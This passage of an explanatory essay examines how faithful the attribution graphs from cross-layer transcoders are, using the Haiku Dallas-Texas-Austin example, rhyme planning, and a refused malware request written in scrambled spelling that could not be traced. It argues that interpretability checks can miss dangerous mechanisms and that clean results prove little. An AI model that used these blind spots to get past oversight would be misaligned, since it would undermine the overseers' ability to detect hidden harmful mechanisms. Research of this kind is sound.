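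*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of error in a small network whose workings are known in advance. The transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations and still match the network's behaviour.

Suppose a network has four switches, a, b, c and d. One layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is on, and exactly one of c and d. The next layer checks whether both answers are yes. Only four settings of the switches pass, so a transcoder could use four early features, one for each passing setting, and have them write the final answer directly. It would be right for all 16 settings, but its graph would contain no intermediate step.

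Training can favour such shortcuts because it penalises active features, and having an already active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Zhuo and colleagues let their transcoder distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers. It used about 14 in the third layer and fewer than one in the last, although the early layers are easy to reproduce.

In Lindsey and colleagues' opening example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the method tends to remove intermediate steps, it is unlikely to have wrongly added the Texas step, but it may have exaggerated the direct path.

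The experiments support the longer path. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features less active, and Haiku named other state capitals. But this intervention changes both paths at once, so it doesn't isolate the direct path. To test the direct path, one could suppress the Dallas features while keeping the Texas features at their normal level and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

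### Close enough for one use but not another

The surrogate is close enough to the truth to show which internal concept to change so that Haiku names a different capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although features for places that aren't American states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

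The experiment tested Haiku's own output, so its success doesn't depend on the error terms being small or on every arrow having the right strength. The surrogate only had to identify features that stand for the state. For a new prompt, someone would have to repeat the experiment and might have to find the strength of the push by trial and error.

The surrogate isn't close enough to the model to show that the model has no dangerous mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They also report that Haiku often chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead or the transcoder may have lacked the right features, and the graph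 looks the same in both cases.

Unusual prompts are particularly difficult to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Someone checking for dangerous behaviour would care about this kind of prompt.

A clean result would prove little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and assume that the method would reveal it one time in four, since nobody has measured the actual detection rate. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a failure to find problems should change our estimate of the danger only modestly.

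Better evidence would require tests on many more prompts, including ones the researchers didn't choose for their clear results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders make attribution graphs for several open models. They can repeat the procedure on those models, with attention free to change in the original model, and count how many of a graph's predictions fail.
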